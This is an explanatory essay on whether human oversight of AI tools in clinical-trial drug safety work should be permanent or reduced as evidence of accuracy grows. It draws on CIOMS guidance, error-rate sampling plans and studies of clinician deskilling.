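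## Whether human oversight should be permanent

Human checks of software are a continuing cost, so sponsors want to know whether they may ever stop them. Suppose a coder has approved every term from a MedDRA coding tool for two years, and independent checks of the tool's choices have found one error in 2,000. On one view, she should continue however accurate the software becomes, because human oversight is part of the design of the process. On the other view, oversight is a safeguard that should be reduced as evidence grows that errors are rare.

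People who disagree about whether human oversight should be permanent often mean different things by "oversight". Someone may insist that a person must always be able to switch the tool off (human-in-command) but accept that nobody approves individual terms (human-in-the-loop). An argument for permanent oversight may therefore support much less human work than it seems to.

### Who holds each position

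The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health supports permanent human oversight in the form of overall control. CIOMS cites it for the principle that protecting human autonomy requires people to remain in control of AI systems. This principle does not depend on how well the systems perform. The FDA's letter to Purolea comes closest to requiring a permanent human in the loop, since it made no exception for tools with a good record.

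The FDA's drug safety scientists are more guarded. They support human oversight of current AI but leave open whether it should be permanent. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?*, write that final decisions "must remain under human oversight". But they reject full automation only for generative AI "as of today", and they expect machine assessment to become increasingly independent, provided that experts can interpret and disagree with it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* describes a similar argument by FDA specialists, that the output of current AI needs human oversight and quality assurance before it informs regulatory decisions.

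The clearest advocates of reducing oversight are the lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises businesses. They want companies to review less as they validate a tool. The drug company in CIOMS's translation example is already considering reducing its oversight. Bryant (2026), of the software vendor ArisGlobal, praises the CIOMS report in *PharmaTimes Magazine* as a way to bring AI into pharmacovigilance without compromising patient safety or human accountability. ArisGlobal benefits if such guidance reassures buyers.

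A vendor can have a commercial interest in arguing for or against permanent oversight. It may argue for fewer checks because its customers want to save labour. But it may also recommend keeping a human in the loop indefinitely, because if the customer's staff approve every output, they share the blame for any error.

### What the arguments for permanence support

| Argument | Most demanding form of oversight it supports | Would better software weaken it? |
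|---|---|---|
| Somebody must be accountable | Command, with enough monitoring to inform it | No |
| Researchers owe participants human judgement | A person in each decision about an individual's treatment | Only slightly |
| New drugs cause events that are absent from past data | A person in each decision about a serious, unexpected event | Probably |
| Models and data change after validation | Monitoring | Not while either can change |

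#### Accountability

Nobody can discipline an AI system, and it has no medical licence that could be revoked. CIOMS holds that AI systems cannot be accountable, and that each organisation answers for its own pharmacovigilance system, including the AI in it. When a tool goes into use, a pharmacovigilance expert typically becomes accountable for its results.

That expert does not have to approve each result, just as the head of a hospital laboratory does not sign every blood test. But she needs the authority to withdraw the tool and enough information to know when to do so. Without both, the sponsor can blame her for an error she could not have prevented. Accountability requires a person to take part in each decision only where the law gives the judgement to an individual, as it does with the investigator's causality assessment.

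#### What researchers owe participants

Trial participants accept risks partly for the benefit of future patients, and researchers arguably owe them a person's attention in return. For participant 0417, this would apply to the decision to stop the drug when her liver enzyme reached ten times the upper limit of normal. It is less clear what she would gain from having a person choose between two similar MedDRA terms.

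Patients seem to value human judgement for its own sake. CIOMS describes "uniqueness neglect", in which patients prefer a human clinician to a more accurate computer because they believe a machine will overlook what is particular to them. If that belief is wrong, a sponsor that kept software out of the decision would give participants worse care. The argument therefore supports adding a person to treatment decisions, but not excluding software from them.

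A critic could reply that researchers owe participants the best decision, whoever makes it. That duty would conflict with having a physician decide if software alone made fewer dangerous mistakes than a physician using the same software. No sponsor has shown this for safety decisions in a trial, so for now sponsors can meet that duty by having a physician decide with the software's help.

#### Events that are absent from past data

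A new drug may injure people in a way that no earlier drug did. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape*, a 2026 systematic review, lists poor detection of rare reactions among the technical problems researchers encountered. CIOMS expects the use of AI in drug safety to move towards early drug development. At that stage a model has few or no reports about the drug to learn from, so this difficulty may grow.

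A new drug reaction is unfamiliar to people as well as to software. A physician may still recognise it by reasoning from how the drug works, but a language model can attempt the same reasoning, and the physician may miss the event because it is rare. The argument therefore depends on how well software and people each handle unfamiliar events, which researchers can test. CIOMS warns that results will look too good if the test covers the same drugs and events as the training data but the tool is used more broadly. A sponsor should test a tool on drugs that the developers left out of its training.

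Until such tests exist, it makes sense for a physician to assess every serious and unexpected event in a trial. This argument is not a reason for her to also read reports of headache that match a term in the coding dictionary.

#### Changes after validation

Software that worked well last year may not work well now, because the vendor may have replaced the model or the trial may have opened sites where staff describe events differently. CIOMS recommends keeping a set of inputs with known correct outputs and running it each time the system changes. This would catch many faults caused by an update, but not those caused by new kinds of reports, because the test set would not contain such reports.

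Regular sampling can catch both. Suppose a coder independently codes 300 events a week, and the sponsor investigates whenever the software was wrong on five or more. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, this would produce a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 2 per cent, the sample would trigger an investigation in the first week about 70 per cent of the time, and within two weeks about 92 per cent of the time. (This assumes that the coder recognises every error.)

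This does not require a person to approve each term. Software could do some of the monitoring, since CIOMS suggests running an independent model alongside the main one. But as long as the tool is in use, a person has to decide what to do when the two models' outputs differ.

### The arguments for reducing oversight

Critics of permanent review argue that it can create false confidence. In the experiment on drafted replies to patients, physicians missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors. If a sponsor assumes that its reviewers will do much better, it may test the software less. For example, a lightly tested tool might make 1,000 errors in 100,000 outputs, and reviewers who catch a third of them would leave 667. If more testing had reduced the tool's errors to 300, the data would be cleaner even without review.

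This is a good argument against relying on untested approvals, but it does not show that monitoring would work better, because people who monitor can become inattentive too. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns of "operator's dropout". People who do not have to stay actively involved in supervising an algorithm come to rely on it too much, and errors become more likely than if they intervened consistently. A sponsor that moves a coder from approving terms to watching a dashboard could therefore make her less useful. Having her code a sample from scratch avoids this problem better than asking her to watch for anything unusual.

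Slow review can also harm patients. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, the plan for a research review, explains that growth in safety data has made it increasingly difficult to assess cases promptly and consistently by manual review alone. Suppose a company receives 400 serious reports a week and its physicians can read 350. After ten weeks, 500 reports are waiting. If the physicians read them in order of arrival, a new one will wait about ten days, past the seven-day deadline for fatal and life-threatening reactions in trials.

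However, the company could use software to put the most urgent reports first and still have a physician read all of them. To clear the backlog, it would need more physicians or less work per report, and software that prepares each case could reduce that work. The review *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance: a narrative review and practical experience with an expert-defined Bayesian network tool* found that the network cut processing times considerably in a working pharmacovigilance centre and agreed closely with experts.

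The argument that human review slows work down is much weaker for a single trial. If a three-year trial has 300 serious events, its physicians receive about two a week, so reading every one is unlikely to cause delay.

The strongest objection to a fixed rule is that it ignores how well the software performs. CIOMS repeats a principle from Ball and Dal Pan, two FDA safety experts, that people should not do work a machine can do well, and machines should not do badly what people can do well. When a tool is rarely wrong, requiring human approval can add more errors than it removes.

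But a sponsor can follow this principle only if it can measure the software's performance. Wu and colleagues call a task "computable" if its inputs, outputs and steps are explicit and there are reliable criteria for judging the result. Checking whether a safety report has all its mandatory fields is computable. Causality assessment is not, because experts' reasoning has not yet been described explicitly. So even someone who wants to reduce oversight as evidence of the software's reliability accumulates would have to keep a physician in that decision for now, because there is no agreed way to show that the physician is unnecessary.

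### Evidence from models that vendors have replaced

Wu and colleagues also compared how well two language models found safety information in the text of case reports. They trained BioBERT, a small model, on reports that people had annotated. They gave Llama-4, a much larger general model, instructions but no training for the task.

| Source of the reports | BioBERT, F1 score | Llama-4, F1 score |
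|---|---|---|
| FAERS (mainly medicines) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| VAERS (vaccines) | 0.53 | 0.31 |

A perfect F1 score would be 1, so neither model came close to working without supervision. But the scoring was strict about where each piece of information began and ended in the text, so a model could lose points even when it found the right event. Llama-4 often gave wrong positions. This matters more to a regulator who needs to trace a finding to its source than to a physician who only wants to know what happened.

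Llama-4 dates from 2025 and newer models have overtaken it, so its scores are poor evidence of what a current model cannot do. Wu and colleagues present them only as an illustration. Good results may not carry over to newer models either. The RECTIFIER trial used GPT-4, and a hospital that installs a newer model cannot assume that it will miss equally few patients, or the same ones.

Published trials take years and vendors replace models within months, so a sponsor will rarely find a published test of the exact system it wants to use. It can still apply a good study's method to its own model and data. Findings about tasks and people are likely to last longer than a model's scores, because better software will not by itself produce an agreed standard for causality, and people will probably keep missing rare errors.

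### How CIOMS combines the two positions

CIOMS states in its report that some human oversight is always required, but it also expects oversight to become "less relevant" in some settings as AI systems surpass people at reviewing data and regulating their own processes.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the passages concern different forms of oversight. CIOMS allows a process to run without a person in or on the loop if a risk assessment justifies it, which would leave human command as the only oversight. The most consistent reading is that CIOMS treats command as permanent, monitoring as the default, and approval of each output as something a sponsor can reduce.

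CIOMS also describes how to reduce it. A company might start with people reviewing a high percentage of the output. As confidence grows, it can gradually reduce how often people check, how many outputs they check, or how closely they look. The reduction should depend on indicators set in advance and on experts' examination of samples, and CIOMS wants the company to document the criteria for both lighter and stricter checks. A sponsor's plan for a coding tool might look like this:

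1. For three months, a coder approves every term before it takes effect.
2. Other coders independently code 3,000 of the same events. If the software was wrong on no more than three, and on none of the serious events, the coder then approves only new wordings and serious events.
3. After any change to the model or the dictionary, she approves everything again for a month.

With three errors in 3,000, the sponsor could say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.26 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and CIOMS gives none. Setting them before anyone sees the results matters more than their exact values, because a manager who wants to save money could otherwise decide afterwards that six errors were acceptable.

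CIOMS's remarks about the more distant future are harder to assess. The executive summary says that some AI systems might eventually develop refined medical and scientific judgement. A later chapter more cautiously suggests that expert systems may assist human experts instead of replacing them. CIOMS supports its suggestion that oversight could become less relevant by citing a 1999 book on swarm intelligence, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and a blog post that invites readers to imagine living in the age of singularity. These sources speculate about technology in general and offer no evidence about drug safety.

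For very complex or high-risk work, however, CIOMS thinks that a human in the loop may not be enough and that people will need new tools to oversee the software adequately. More capable AI could therefore require more elaborate oversight in one part of a safety department and less in another.

To test whether software had developed medical judgement, physicians and software would separately assess early reports about new drugs, and both sets of assessments would be compared with what larger studies later found. This would take years, but would show whose judgement was better. Agreement with experts would prove little, because experts disagree among themselves. Old cases would make the test less fair, because a language model may have read about known safety signals in training and, as CIOMS points out, experts cannot be blinded to signals they already know about.

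If the software outperformed physicians, there would be much less reason to have a physician assess every unexpected event. The argument for keeping humans in charge would still hold, because software cannot be held accountable for its decisions, however good its judgement.

Companies helped write the report, and many of them would save money if checks became lighter. Takeda and Merck KGaA also hosted two of the working group's meetings. This involvement is a reason to read the passages on reducing oversight carefully, though regulators also took part, and the default CIOMS chose is not especially convenient for companies.

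### Whether reviewers keep their skills

All these plans assume that a competent person will be available when the software fails. The best-known evidence that this assumption may be wrong comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

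The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 doctors were all experienced. Their rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

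The fall in detection rates could have other causes, such as differences in the patients or the season between the two periods. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates, which the researchers took as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. But if a centre's starting rate was high partly by luck, it would tend to fall anyway.

A longer Norwegian trial did not show the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

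| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A moderate loss of skill is therefore still possible, though probably not one as large as in Poland, where the corresponding figure was 0.69. (The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.)

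The results for inexperienced doctors matter more for the supply of future experts. These doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between them, their detection without it was not significantly better than at the start (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They may therefore have learned nothing from using the AI. This result is uncertain because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

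Some evidence is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, although the study included only six doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. The colonoscopy studies show that loss of skill is a reasonable concern but not an inevitable result of using AI.

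There seem to be no comparable measurements for pharmacovigilance staff. Studies of trial staff, such as the Octozi experiment, did not retest people without the software after months of use. The risk could be greater for a coder than for the Polish doctors, because the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI, while a coder may never again choose a term unaided. But the coder can look a term up in the dictionary, and a doctor who overlooks a polyp has nothing to consult.

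### Where future experts will come from

Even if today's experts keep their skills, somebody has to replace them when they leave. CIOMS expects AI to take over repetitive work and make some jobs obsolete, which could leave pharmacovigilance with a smaller, less diverse and less experienced workforce. It compares this to the effects of moving work offshore. CIOMS also expects new jobs in testing and overseeing AI, but those require people who can tell when the software is wrong. Many of today's experts learned to do that by doing the repetitive work themselves.

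The experts are also helping to build the software that may take over such work. *Distilling AI Workforce-Readiness Competencies for U.S. Pharmacists from Job Advertisements* describes employers recruiting pharmacists to write model answers, correct an AI system's reasoning and set the criteria for judging it. The study calls this a potential automation paradox, because pharmacists' knowledge makes AI better at tasks that pharmacists used to do. Job advertisements cannot show whether pharmacists will lose work as a result, and according to the study, tasks will probably shift rather than disappear.

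A shortage of experts would weaken both permanent oversight and oversight that is reduced as evidence accumulates. A permanent rule that a person must approve every output protects nobody if the reviewer can no longer recognize a wrong one. Reducing oversight also depends on experts, because they produce the correct answers that a sponsor uses to measure the software's accuracy.

A reduction in human oversight would also be hard to reverse. CIOMS recommends returning to full human review when a tool starts to fail, but a sponsor can do that only if it still has the staff. If the software codes 3,000 events a week and the sponsor has to switch it off, coding them by hand at a minute each would take 50 hours a week. A department that has kept one part-time coder could not keep up, and training another would take months.

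The weekly sample of 300 events could help train junior coders as well as monitor the software. If juniors code the sample without seeing the software's choices, and an experienced coder then reviews the disagreements with them, they practise on real cases while the sponsor measures the software's error rate. The coding itself would take about five hours a week. Nobody knows whether that is enough practice to produce an expert, so the sponsor should also test the juniors with planted errors and give them more unaided work if they miss too many.
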